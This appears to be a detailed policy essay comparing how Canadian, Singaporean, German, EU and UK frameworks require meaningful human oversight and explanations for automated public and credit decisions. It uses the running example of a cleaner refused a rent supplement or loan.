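The weighting is also debatable. Questions about impact can add up to 52 points and the type of decision up to 8, while questions about data can add up to 55. A system that scored the maximum for impact and decision type and zero on everything else would have 60 points, or 36 per cent, and would be on Level II. A real system would probably score some points elsewhere, but the example shows that severe consequences for the client do not by themselves guarantee that a human makes the decision.

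If the department does not know the answer to a question on the form, it should choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for mitigation questions, because the department gets no credit for a safeguard it cannot confirm. But it can understate risk, since an office that knows little about its software could get a lower risk score than one that has studied it. The answers are published, which offers some protection because outsiders can read them and object. The department must also complete the form again before launch and update it when the system changes.

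### Singapore's matrix

The PDPC's voluntary framework is much simpler. It arranges decisions in a matrix by the severity and probability of harm to an individual, each rated high or low. An organisation locates its decision in the matrix and then chooses between a human in, over or out of the loop.

The PDPC's matrix doesn't assign a level of human involvement to each combination of severity and probability of harm, though cases such as an online shop's product recommendations are easy to decide. The PDPC also expects organisations to consider whether the harm is physical or intangible, whether they can reverse it, and whether human involvement is practical. For safety-critical systems, a person should be able to take control or, if that isn't possible, shut the system down safely.

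The rent office would be using a framework meant mainly for companies. The severity is high because the cleaner could lose her home, but the probability is harder to judge. If the software wrongly refuses 2% of applicants, the office might call that low, but with 50,000 applications a year, that is 1,000 people. The matrix covers the risk to an individual, so the rating is the same for 50 applications as for 50,000. The German commission explicitly considers the number of people affected and would rate the larger programme as more critical.

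The hardest case for the office is harm that is severe but unlikely. An official could decide each refusal, or the software could send out the decisions while a supervisor watched for anything unusual. The framework allows either option if the office can justify it. This makes the matrix flexible enough for both a bank and a clothing shop, but it also means that two offices with identical software could reach opposite conclusions.

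### The German Ethics Council's test

The German Ethics Council's *Humans and Machines* (2023), which the president of the German parliament requested in October 2020, has no risk levels. Instead, the council considers whether handing tasks to machines expands, diminishes or replaces people's ability to act in medicine, schools, public communication and public administration. It uses the term human "authorship" to mean that people originate their actions and can guide them by principles they have set themselves.

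Unlike the other two effects, replacement is usually intentional. A loss of ability, for example, can happen gradually and unnoticed. Replacing a person in one task can also expand what that person can do elsewhere. In the council's example, doctors who leave monotonous image analysis to software detect tumours earlier and have more time for patients. But they may lose skills if they delegate too much, or grow careless because they trust the output.

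The answer therefore depends on whose authorship we consider. The council wants anyone who transfers a task to AI to consider who gains opportunities and who bears risks, and to be open about the transfer with those affected. It cites social services as a case where people become the objects of decisions made by software. In the rent office, full automation may let officials do more with their day but leave the cleaner with nobody to talk to.

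The council sets two limits that do not depend on the probability of harm.

The council rejects the complete replacement of doctors by AI because it would endanger patients' welfare, and it does not accept a staff shortage as a justification. In complex treatment, a patient needs another person to deal with, however much technology supports that person. This position still allows AI to do a great deal of medical work, and the council wants AI that has proved superior to reach every patient group it could help. In psychotherapy, apps have already replaced therapists in some cases, at least in practice. The council acknowledges that these apps may reach people who would otherwise get help too late or never, but it worries about their quality, about privacy, and about users becoming emotionally attached to them.

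The other limit is that the council wants a person at the end of the process who is able and obliged to take responsibility. It reasons that only people can act intentionally, so only people can be responsible. Naming someone is not enough, because the council holds that moral responsibility requires the ability to influence events in an active, purposeful and controlled way. An official who must confirm a refusal without time to examine it hardly has that ability.

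How far this demand extends is less clear, because the council also says that responsibility may lie with people in different roles and within an institution. The head of the rent office could claim to be the person responsible for all 50,000 decisions because they approved the software and can switch it off. This is plausible for a fault that affects thousands of claims, but much less so for the refusal of the cleaner's claim, which the head never saw and could not have changed in time. The demand adds something to ordinary managerial liability only if it requires someone who can answer for her particular case.

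The council comes closest to setting out a scale of risk when it discusses public administration. The more strongly a decision affects someone's legal position, the more officials should question the software's standard categories and add considerations from the individual case. Because people tend to trust automated results too readily, the council also wants safeguards against following recommendations without examining them, and it has suggested reconsidering which choices officials must justify.

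### Where the four answers differ

All four schemes would let the software prepare the cleaner's file. They also permit a recommendation, though on different conditions, and disagree most about an automatic refusal:

| Scheme | The software recommends refusal | The software refuses by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Data Ethics Commission | yes, with extra safeguards | yes, after a risk assessment and with individual reasons |
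| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | yes; at Levels III and IV a person must make the final decision | only at Levels I and II |
| PDPC | yes | left to the organisation, though severe harm weighs against it |
| German Ethics Council | yes, if the official really examines the case | no, if the council's demand applies to each refusal |

The two German bodies disagree, although they gave their advice within four years of each other. The commission judges a system largely by the harm its decisions could cause. If the software became so accurate that wrongful refusals almost disappeared, its criticality would fall and the case for involving an official would weaken. The council would welcome the accuracy but would still want someone to take responsibility for the refusal. The commission also hoped to give citizens the benefit of the best available technology, so it was more willing than the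 council to treat slow, manual administration as a drawback.

A personal encounter matters less here than the Ethics Council's position on doctors might suggest, because checking income against a threshold does not obviously require one. If the office also decided whether a family in crisis needed a social worker, it would be much harder to argue that a machine could handle the whole process.

An office might try to satisfy everyone by automating approvals and sending every proposed refusal to an official. This fits the German commission's advice well, and the Ethics Council could accept it more easily than automatic refusals. But Canada's rule requires an official to make the final decision at Levels III and IV whatever the outcome, so the office could not automate approvals at those levels. This seems reasonable because a mistaken approval can also do harm, as it would if the cleaner received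 money for a year and then had to repay it.

Of the four, only Canada makes human involvement depend on a published calculation. The office and the cleaner's lawyer can both see how the score was reached, even if they disagree with it. Under the PDPC's matrix, the lawyer would first have to find out how the office had judged severity and probability. The Ethics Council's test requires the most judgement, and two careful people applying it could disagree about whether the rent software diminishes anyone's authorship.

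### Rules that rely on review afterwards

Other governments and regulators focus less on who makes the first decision than on what happens when someone objects. Britain moved in this direction in 2025 with the Data (Use and Access) Act. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025), an analysis of how to prevent discrimination by AI, explains that the Act permits most solely automated decisions by default, whereas the earlier law prohibited them with exceptions. The new permission covers decisions based on ordinary personal data, such as most credit predictions, but does not extend in the same way to special categories such as health data. A British office could therefore automate a rent supplement more easily than a disability benefit that depends on medical records.

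The safeguards apply to significant decisions made without "meaningful human involvement". Critics have objected that this phrase is ambiguous and encourages token involvement. An office might add a reviewer to avoid the safeguards, and the person affected could then get a hurried review instead of a right to human intervention. The government has the power to define which kinds of involvement count as meaningful.

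The Global Privacy Assembly (2025), an international body of privacy regulators, is also concerned with review. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA) advises agencies to preserve the review rights that people would have if an official had made the decision.

| Document | Date | Legal force | Human involvement | What the affected person can expect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act | 2025 | binding law | intervention by a person after a significant, solely automated decision | information about the decision, and the chance to comment on it and contest it |
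| Global Privacy Assembly resolution | 2025 | not binding | timely review by a person, on request, where a decision may significantly affect basic rights | a real opportunity to contest the decision |
| DTA guidance | undated | guidance for government agencies | someone who can answer questions about the decision in a court or tribunal | notice of how to seek review, and reasons where the law already gives a right to them |

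The cleaner gets a review afterwards only if she asks for one. She has to understand that software refused her, know that she can object, and do so before the rent is due. Under Canada's upper levels, a person would decide her claim without her having to do any of this. But a reviewer who sees only contested cases can spend far longer on each. If 500 of 10,000 refused applicants object, an office with 1,000 hours available could spend two hours on each objection. If it reviewed all 10,000 refusals, it would have six minutes for each.

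The Australian requirement to explain a refusal before a tribunal implies that whoever explains it must have understood the system beforehand, or at least have access to a record that makes sense of it. An agency that takes this seriously may have to reject software it would otherwise have bought.

### Less oversight, more testing

The 2019 European guidelines add that, other things being equal, the less oversight a person can exercise over an AI system, the more extensive its testing and the stricter its governance must be. An office that lets software decide rent supplements alone would have to test it more thoroughly than an office where an official examines every claim.

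Canada's questionnaire similarly lets an office with enough mitigation points move to a lower level and do without a human final decision. But the directive mostly requires safeguards in combination. A Level IV system needs a human final decision, the most training, and review by at least two outside experts, while Level II requires only one expert. The European rule doesn't specify how much testing makes up for reduced oversight, or a level of risk at which testing can no longer replace it. The phrase "other things being equal" limits the rule to systems with comparable potential for harm, so it offers little help in deciding whether to automate the potentially more harmful ones at all.

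Testing can make up for a missing official with some types of error but not others. Suppose the software misreads irregular wages. The office could run it on 1,000 old applications from people with changing hours, compare the results with correct decisions, and find the fault before it affected anyone. An official who handles one file at a time might take months to notice the pattern. But suppose the residence register wrongly lists a former tenant at the cleaner's address, and the software counts his income as hers. No test on old applications would reveal that mistake, but an official who telephoned her might clear it up in five minutes.

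Stricter governance could close part of this gap. The office could check a random sample of refusals by telephone each week and make one named manager responsible for suspending automatic refusals if more than a set share were wrong. The cleaner would still have to appeal unless her file was in the sample.

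## What makes human oversight meaningful

A law that asks only for human involvement is satisfied even when an official signs the software's refusal without opening the file. That official will not discover that the residence register is wrong, as they might have by telephoning the cleaner.

### The rule against solely automated decisions

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. An organisation may still make such a decision if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. It must then provide safeguards, which under the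 contract and consent exceptions include at least the right to have a person intervene, to state one's view and to contest the decision.

The word "solely" creates a loophole. If an official signs every refusal, the rent office can argue that no refusal rests solely on the software, so neither the restriction nor the safeguards apply. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, points out that such wording gives organisations a reason to add a superficial reviewer.

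Critics call it rubber-stamping when a reviewer approves outputs without examining them. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee described reviewers who look at an automated decision for three to five seconds so that the organisation can say a human made it, and called this "quasi-automation" (openparliament.ca).

In joint guidelines on Article 22, the EU's data protection authorities tried early on to stop organisations from using nominal human involvement to avoid the article. *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft from the Dutch data protection authority (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens), quotes the main passages, which say that an organisation cannot escape the article by "fabricating human involvement" and that oversight has to be more than "a token gesture". The UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) took the same position in 2020, writing that a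 decision stays within Article 22 even if a human has "rubber-stamped" it. Organisations still had to work out for themselves what kind of involvement would count.

### The SCHUFA ruling

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) considered another way around Article 22, in which one company calculates a score and another makes the decision. The German company SCHUFA supplies businesses with scores that predict how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to delete some that she considered wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its method, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its business customers made the decisions.

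The CJEU held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led to refusal in almost all cases. SCHUFA, the agency that calculated the score, had argued that it made no decision. On that view, nobody had to explain the score to the loan applicant, since the lender generally would not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The ruling meant that SCHUFA's scoring needed one of the exceptions in Article 22 of the GDPR, and the German court seriously doubted that German law provided a valid one. The CJEU also read the article as a prohibition, which applies whether or not the affected person invokes it.

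The ruling shifts attention from whether a person signed a decision to how much the machine influenced it. In a letter published by the Staten-Generaal, the country's parliament, the Dutch government interprets the ruling as covering cases where a person makes the final decision. This seems right for credit scores, since the court did not ask whether a bank employee had approved the refusals. It is less certain for the rent office. The court was worried about a gap that arises when one company holds the information and another makes the decision, but the rent office runs its own software and does both. The court also did not say how strongly a decision must draw on a score. A bank that refuses nearly everyone with a low score is covered, but one that refuses 60% of them might not be.

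A broad reading could cause trouble for authorities that use software to choose which cases to investigate. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (2024) advised that they may do this without specific legislation if they have examined and dealt with the risk of discrimination beforehand, and if a person then meaningfully assesses each selected case. Whether an authority meets the second condition depends on what counts as a meaningful assessment.

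### What regulators count as meaningful

Green surveyed 41 laws, guidance documents and other official papers on human oversight of government algorithms, and sorted them by what they ask for:

| Approach | Number | Kind of document | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restrict solely automated decisions | 20 | all proposed or passed laws | Article 22 |
| Stress human discretion | 14 | one law, three guidance documents, ten papers on American risk assessment tools | Canada's directive |
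| Ask for meaningful human input | 7 | two proposed or passed laws, five guidance documents | Washington State's law on facial recognition |

Twelve of the laws in the first group explicitly let people request human intervention after an automated decision. In the second group, discretion often serves to defend a controversial tool. The company that developed COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will be arrested again, acknowledged that the software makes mistakes and said staff should override it where appropriate. Wisconsin's supreme court accepted the use of COMPAS in sentencing on the understanding that judges would exercise discretion.

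None of the seven documents in the last group defines "meaningful" precisely or gives a test for whether a particular arrangement qualifies. Green finds three common elements in them: the reviewer can disagree with the algorithm, understands how it works, and considers all the relevant information without depending on the algorithm. He accepts that laws often use standards that depend on context, but he thinks at least some of these elements should then improve decisions, and experiments lead him to doubt that they do.

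Britain has since put the word into its data protection law. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, reports that the provisions of the Data (Use and Access) Act that replaced Article 22 took effect on 5 February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision", so a token signature fails even on a literal reading. ICO's *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), draft guidance on automated decision-making, gives criteria for the person involved, who should:

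- review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome
- be able to influence the outcome
- have the discretion and authority to alter the decision
- have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks
- take into account the data and factors behind the decision

The ICO applies these criteria to every decision about a person. Spot checks are not enough, because the unchecked decisions have no human involvement. The review has to come before the organisation applies the decision, and designing the system or entering the data does not count. The law firm Edwin Coe, in its briefing *AI and recruitment*, expected a final version later in 2026 and a statutory code of practice after that.

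Many employers would have to change their practices to meet these criteria. The ICO examined recruitment at more than 30 employers and found that they often relied solely on automated tools without effective oversight, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*.

The Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, published its final guidance on meaningful human intervention in July 2025. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, assessors must know enough about AI and consider all relevant factors, including those the algorithm does not use. The authority's press release, *Better decision-making with AI* (2025), mentions that time pressure and an unclear system can affect the outcome.

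According to the consultation draft, a decision might still count as solely automated if assessors have no room to judge whether factors the algorithm missed are relevant. In one of its examples, an algorithm flags a warehouse worker for clocking in late, and the assessor sees that the worker had a dental appointment that day. The ICO has a similar example, in which a human resources manager issues a warning for lateness after reviewing the clocking-in data, and treats this as meaningful involvement. But a manager who reviewed only that data would confirm that the worker was late without learning about a dental appointment.

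### What the AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act starts from the design of the system. The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the text as of 27 July 2026. Providers must design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use, with measures that match the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider builds these measures into the system, specifies them for the deployer to carry out, or does both. The overseers must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

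- Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies and faults. An official at the rent office should know, for example, that the software tends to misread irregular wages.
- Remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system's output.
- Interpret the output correctly. If the screen shows "82", the official should know whether this is the probability that the applicant qualifies or a ranking against other applicants.
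- Decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output. The official can approve the cleaner's claim although the software recommends refusal.
- Intervene in the system's operation or stop it safely. If the software suddenly refuses everyone in one district, someone can halt it without losing the claims in progress.

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, find this list rather loose. The requirement for a stop button is concrete, but the requirement to properly understand the system's limitations could mean almost anything. They also think it odd to single out automation bias when exhaustion, poor motivation and other biases matter too. The article mentions interpreting the output but not understanding the input. This gap would matter to the cleaner because the error is in the register.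 The software's refusal follows correctly from the income it counted, so an official who studies only the output will find nothing wrong.

The Act is stricter about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. A deployer may not act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. If each checker wrongly confirms one false match in ten, and their errors are independent, both will confirm one in a hundred. But two people who look at the same blurred photograph will tend to make the same mistake, so the real figure would probably be higher.

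The two-person check does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate, so a European country could exempt its police by law. False matches in these areas can do some of the worst damage. Green describes how police in Detroit arrested a man solely because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong, the first known case of its kind in the United States.

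A provider can make oversight possible, but the deployer has to appoint someone to do it. Sterz and colleagues explain that Article 26(2) requires deployers to give overseers the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Commission's original proposal included this requirement only in its non-binding preamble. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26(2) explicitly mentions time, though "support" could include it. An office that gave overseers a few seconds per case would struggle to show that their oversight could be effective, but one that gave them three minutes might well believe it had complied.

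### Four conditions for effective oversight

Article 14 requires effective oversight without defining "effective". Sterz and colleagues, who treat "effective" and "meaningful" as synonyms, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. In their view an overseer is effective if and only if he or she meets four conditions:

- causal power: the overseer can change the system or its effects
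- epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and choose a remedy
- self-control: the overseer can decide on any available action and carry it through
- fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risks, while giving proper weight to other interests

Someone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for the result. An effective overseer is therefore a morally responsible person with fitting intentions. All four conditions are matters of degree, and how much of each is enough depends on the context.

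Each condition can fail even when an organisation believes it has good oversight. The EDPS lists false assumptions that lead to this belief, including the assumption that human operators have the authority to decide. In 2020 England's exams regulator, Ofqual, used an algorithm to standardise grades, and about 40% of students received lower grades than their teachers had predicted. Ofqual's external advisory group had no power to change how the regulator applied the algorithm. Sterz and colleagues would say that the group lacked causal power. Officials who formally have such power may still not use it because they fear the consequences of overruling a machine that turns out to be right.

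Two other assumptions are that a system will only meet the conditions its designers expected, and that it will hand control to a person when something unusual happens. In 2016 a Tesla on autopilot crashed fatally after failing to detect a white truck against a bright sky. A system may not detect that it has reached the limits of its competence, so its designers have to build in a way to alert someone. The EDPS gives the example of a benefits system that calls in an official when an applicant's declared income conflicts with the records.

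The EDPS also rejects the assumption that people and machines work better together. Boeing expected software on its 737 MAX to handle routine adjustments while pilots dealt with anything that needed judgement. The pilots, who had too little training and information, struggled to override the software when it pushed the nose down, and two planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019.

Sterz and colleagues use "self-control" to mean more than being awake and sober. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so dull that a normal person's mind wanders, that person lacks self-control in this sense, and the fault lies with the job. The EDPS similarly rejects the assumption that automation does not influence human judgement. A recommendation frames the choice before the official has thought about it.

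An overseer's intentions can go wrong without malice. A manager who must both find the best candidates and prevent unfairness may face a conflict if the only way to correct the unfairness is to invite applicants who look weaker. In an example from the Dutch consultation draft, a firm that assesses insurance claims tells its assessors not to decide in favour of policyholders too often. These assessors may fail to protect policyholders even if they have authority, knowledge and time.

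The legal texts cover the four conditions unevenly. Sterz and colleagues make the comparison for the AI Act, and the ICO's criteria show a similar pattern:

| Condition | AI Act | ICO's draft guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | power to override, reverse or stop; authority | ability to influence the outcome; authority to alter the decision |
| Epistemic access | understanding the system and its output; competence and training | training; considering the relevant data and factors |
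| Self-control | awareness of automation bias, in part | no direct equivalent |
| Fitting intentions | no direct equivalent | no direct equivalent |

Some of this is unavoidable, since a law can hardly make staff care about their work, even if it requires their office to train them. The law can still address the causes of bad intentions, for instance by forbidding bonuses based on the number of refusals.

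Gaube and colleagues look less at the individual overseer and more at the organisation and the results. They describe oversight as a deliberate activity, which someone has to assign, and measure its success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe. Oversight can achieve this in three increasingly demanding ways:

- handover: a person takes over when the system fails or reaches its limits
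- error detection: a person recognises bad outputs and decides whether to override them
- synergy: a person overrides the bad outputs and leaves the good ones alone, up to the point where the two together do better than either alone

The two approaches could disagree about a conscientious official who often overrides the software and is usually wrong. By Gaube and colleagues' measure, his oversight fails because he adds harm. He seems to meet Sterz and colleagues' four conditions, but they could reply that he lacks the second, epistemic access, since he evidently cannot tell good outputs from bad ones. That reply is fair, but it means that an office has to compare the official's decisions with the right answers to confirm this condition, because training certificates cannot confirm it.

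### Authority but three minutes per file

Suppose a caseworker at the rent office reviews every refusal the software recommends. He can approve any claim with one click, and nobody has ever reprimanded him for doing so. But he has three minutes per file, or 140 files in a seven-hour day.

The overseer has causal power because he has a real option to intervene, even if it is unattractive. Sterz and colleagues distinguish unattractive options from ones that are not real. Time pressure would remove his option only in an extreme case, for example if the letter went out before he could react.

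The caseworker depends on the file for what he knows about the case. In three minutes he can check whether the software added up twelve months of wages correctly, but not whether the former tenant still lives at the cleaner's address, which would take a telephone call. He may not even realise that he should ask, because the false entry in the register looks like any other.

The other two conditions may not hold. His attention will probably have slipped by the hundredth file. He could telephone the cleaner, but a ten-minute call uses up the time for three other applicants. He may want to treat her fairly, but if his manager judges him by the number of files he closes, every call counts against him.

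The caseworker oversees the arithmetic reasonably well and the household question poorly, though he signs both kinds of refusal in the same way. If Sterz and colleagues are right, he is not morally responsible for the cleaner's refusal, because he could not have known about the mistake in the time he had. The manager who set the three-minute limit had more power to prevent it. The EDPS warns organisations against using human oversight as a fallback for responsibility when a system fails, and this caseworker would be easy to blame.

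An official's signature on an AI-assisted decision may carry little legal weight. Under the ICO's criteria, the official has to take into account the factors behind the decision. If he cannot do that for one applicant, her refusal could count as solely automated, while the refusal of another applicant with a simple case would not. The office might not know which of its decisions are solely automated, because its records show the same click for both kinds.

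The office could use the same hours differently. At three minutes each, 1,000 refusals take 50 hours. If 800 of them are simple and take one minute each, the office has nearly 37 hours left for the other 200, or 11 minutes per file, which is enough time for a telephone call.

Someone still has to decide which files get one minute and which get 11. If the office sorted them by the software's confidence, the cleaner's file might get only one minute, because nothing in the register entry would lower that confidence. The office would do better to sort by the kind of question, so that every refusal that depends on who lives in the household gets 11 minutes, regardless of the software's confidence.

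### Giving reasons for following the machine

Even with 11 minutes, the caseworker may follow the software because disagreeing is more work, especially if he has to write a report when he departs from a recommendation but not when he follows it. Sterz and colleagues note that people who know they must file a report after overriding a system may accept its output even when it is wrong.

The German Ethics Council has recommended examining whether reversing this duty would be an appropriate precaution against automation bias. Officials would then have to justify following a recommendation rather than departing from it.

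The reversal would make agreeing take some effort. To explain why the cleaner does not qualify, the caseworker would have to write that another adult in her household has an income, and he might then wonder how he knows this. The office could also check the written reasons for signs of rubber-stamping, which one click per file does not give. A manager would have grounds for suspicion if 300 refusals gave the same reason in the same words.

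Requiring officials to justify every decision would also be time-consuming, because they presumably agree with a decent system most of the time. Suppose caseworkers depart from 50 of 1,000 recommendations and need five minutes to write down their reasons for each decision. Justifying the departures takes about 4 hours. Justifying the other 950 decisions takes about 79 hours, which is more than the office spends on the reviews themselves. Under that pressure, officials would soon rubber-stamp recommendations by pasting in a standard paragraph, which would take longer than simply approving them.

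Officials might also disagree with the software just to avoid the writing that agreeing would require. If it recommended refusal, they would then approve people who do not qualify, some of whom might later have to repay the money. Refusing people who do qualify, after the software recommended approval, would be much worse. Green's review of the evidence suggests that people often override algorithms in the wrong cases, so more disagreement is not in itself an improvement.

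The suggestion looks most promising if the office limits it to cases where the software recommends refusal. German authorities generally have to give applicants reasons for a refusal anyway, so this would add little writing. The office could also require the caseworker to name one fact he checked himself, which is harder to paste in. But most of the benefit would be lost if the software drafted the reasons, because the caseworker could then approve both the recommendation and the reasons without reading them.

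Sterz and colleagues mention another way to encourage independent judgement, which is to show the official the recommendation only after he has made up his own mind. If the caseworker recorded his provisional decision first, he would not have to justify agreeing with the software, and the office could see how often he changed his mind after seeing its answer. But he would have to work through the whole file each time, which would use up much of the time the software was supposed to save.

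## What explainability requires, and for whom

Guidelines often use "transparency" or "explainability" for four different things: telling people that AI is in use, describing how it works in general, explaining why it made a particular recommendation, and giving the reason for a decision. A caseworker who refuses a rent supplement and writes "another adult in the household has an income" has given a reason for the decision, but he has not explained why the software recommended refusal and may not know.

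Suppose the cleaner asks a bank for a loan of 5,000 euros to buy a car. Software scores her application and the bank refuses it. The bank could tell her any of the following:

- disclosure: "We use an AI system to assess loan applications."
- general description: "The system scores applicants on income, time in their current job and missed payments. We lend to people who score at least 30."
- explanation of the output: "You scored 27. You got 24 points for your income and 6 for your years in the job, and lost 3 for a missed payment."
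- justification: "We refuse applicants below 30 because too many borrowers with such scores have been unable to repay, and a loan they can't repay harms them too."

A bank can explain exactly why it refused a loan without justifying the refusal. If its system took off points for an applicant's postcode, the bank could report this accurately, but the postcode might be a bad reason to refuse anyone. The German Ethics Council warns against treating correlations as explanations or justifications, and wants people to assess them on their merits. For example, people who apply at midnight may well repay less often than others, but that doesn't show why they do, or whether a cleaner who works late should lose points for it.

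The UK Information Commissioner's Office guidance *What goes into an explanation?* describes the primary aim of explaining a decision as justifying the result to the person it affects. The organisation using the system does this partly by showing that everyone involved in developing it acted responsibly. But a responsibly developed system can still refuse someone wrongly, so this part of the justification doesn't show that the person's own result was correct.

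### What each audience has to decide

According to the European Commission's summary, the 2019 European guidelines call for explanations "adapted to the stakeholder concerned". The ICO distinguishes between staff who use the system, people affected by the decision (with particular attention to children and vulnerable groups), and auditors. These groups need different information because they make different decisions.

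The loan officer has to decide whether to override the score. The list of points helps her a little, but knowing that the system is unreliable for people with irregular wages may help her more. She also needs to know what the system leaves out, such as a new contract that starts next month.

The cleaner has to decide whether to contest the bank's refusal. The bank's file wrongly records a missed payment, and she may be the only person who knows this is an error. She therefore needs to see the record and know whom to contact. Knowing how the model works internally is of little use to her.

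A regulator has to find out whether the bank follows the law across all its decisions. A thousand refusal letters that mention low income don't show whether applicants with the same income in another district got loans. The regulator therefore needs records of many decisions and the ability to test the system.

The Ethics Council asks for standards that vary with the task, the audience and the context, including whether disclosure comes before, during or after a decision. It also considers transparency neither necessary nor sufficient for control. A loan officer can switch off a system she doesn't understand, and even a fully transparent system is uncontrolled if nobody is allowed to correct it.

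### Explicability and its substitutes

Explicability is one of the four principles in the High-Level Expert Group's 2019 guidelines. Under this principle, organisations should make their processes transparent, communicate openly what their systems are for and can do, and explain decisions, as far as possible, to those directly and indirectly affected. The group's main reason is that people cannot properly contest a decision without this information. The group calls for more explicability when a wrong output would have more serious consequences, so a parole decision requires more than a shopping recommendation.

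The group accepts that nobody can always explain why a model produced a particular output. In such cases it allows other measures, provided that the system as a whole respects fundamental rights. The bank could use all three of the group's examples:

- Traceability: the bank records the data, the version of the model and the steps that led to each score. It can then find out which register supplied the missed payment.
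- Auditability: outside examiners can test the system, and may discover that it refuses too many people with irregular wages.
- Open communication about capabilities: the bank tells staff and applicants where the system is less accurate.

The cleaner cannot learn from any of these substitutes why she got 27 points. Traceability could help someone find the wrong entry, but only if they look for it. An audit might help later applicants like her. The substitutes are therefore much more useful to the overseer and the regulator than to the affected person, although the group justifies explicability largely by the affected person's need to contest the decision.

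A bank could also make an explanation impossible by buying an opaque system when an interpretable one would have worked. The ICO suggests that organisations address this earlier, by asking whether the interpretability of the model they have chosen matches its effect on people.

### The six British types

The ICO and the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, distinguish six types of explanation:

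| Type | What it covers | For the refused loan |
|---|---|---|
| Rationale | the reasons for the outcome, in plain language | how income, job and missed payment produced the score |
| Responsibility | who develops and manages the system, and who can review a decision | the team that handles objections, and how long it takes |
| Data | which data the organisation used, and how | the income figure and the missed payment, with their sources |
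| Fairness | steps against bias, and whether the person received equitable treatment | how the bank treated applicants with similar finances |
| Safety and performance | accuracy, reliability, security and robustness | how often the system misjudges applicants |
| Impact | effects on the person and on society | how the bank monitors what refusals do to people |

Each type can concern the process or the outcome. A process-based explanation shows that the organisation followed good practice in designing and using the system, while an outcome-based one clarifies a particular decision. Under "data", for example, a process-based explanation could describe how the bank checks its sources in general, but only an outcome-based one, showing the cleaner the entries the bank used about her, would reveal the mistake.

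Under the ICO's guidance, *Explaining decisions made with AI*, organisations don't have to give everyone all six types of explanation. This is sensible, because few applicants want to read about cybersecurity, but a bank could choose the types that are easiest to write. The guidance can't prevent that because it is good practice, not a statutory code. The ICO also lists the guidance as under review because of the Data (Use and Access) Act.

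Even when a loan officer makes the final decision with help from an AI system, the ICO expects the bank to explain how and why she reached it.

### Articles 13 and 86 of the AI Act

The AI Act requires the provider to inform the deployer and the deployer to answer the affected person.

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough for deployers to interpret the output and use it appropriately. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, a system's instructions must cover its purpose, expected accuracy, foreseeable risks and human oversight measures. Providers must describe performance for particular groups only "when appropriate", and the system's ability to help explain its output only "where applicable". So a provider could apparently sell the bank a system that cannot explain individual scores, as long as the bank can still interpret and use them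 appropriately.

Article 86 gives the affected person a right to an explanation from the deployer, under conditions set out on the European Commission's *Article 86* page. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses, other than critical infrastructure. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision.

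The right to an explanation under Article 86 is not limited to solely automated decisions, so the cleaner has this right even if a loan officer made the decision. A patient has no such right against a hospital whose diagnostic software is high-risk only as a medical device, because Article 86 covers systems on the list of high-risk uses, not those that are high-risk because they are regulated products.

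*Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, describes the system's role as fairly easy to explain. The bank would state when in the process it used the system, how far the output determined the decision, how much discretion staff had to depart from it, and how they used that discretion in this case. If the bank answered the last point honestly, the cleaner would learn whether anyone had really examined her application.

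The "main elements" of the decision are harder to define. The legal scholar Hacker doubts that they generally include which inputs influenced the output most, except where that influence is itself a main element of the decision. Hospes and colleagues argue that deployers should disclose how much weight each factor had, because this can reveal discrimination. They also want the explanation to include the input data. The European Parliament's version of the article expressly required the input data, but the final text does not, and a court could conclude that the legislators dropped the requirement on purpose. Hospes and colleagues reply that the explanation is supposed to help people exercise their rights, which they can hardly do without knowing what data the deployer used.

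That reply is persuasive for a case like the cleaner's, where the data are wrong. She would probably have another way to check them, since her income and payment record are personal data that she can request under the General Data Protection Regulation. The gap would matter more for other inputs, such as the average default rate in her district. The German Ethics Council wants affected people to have access to the basis for a decision, especially one that intrudes deeply into their lives. This broader demand would presumably cover both kinds of input. The Council sets particularly high standards for public authorities.

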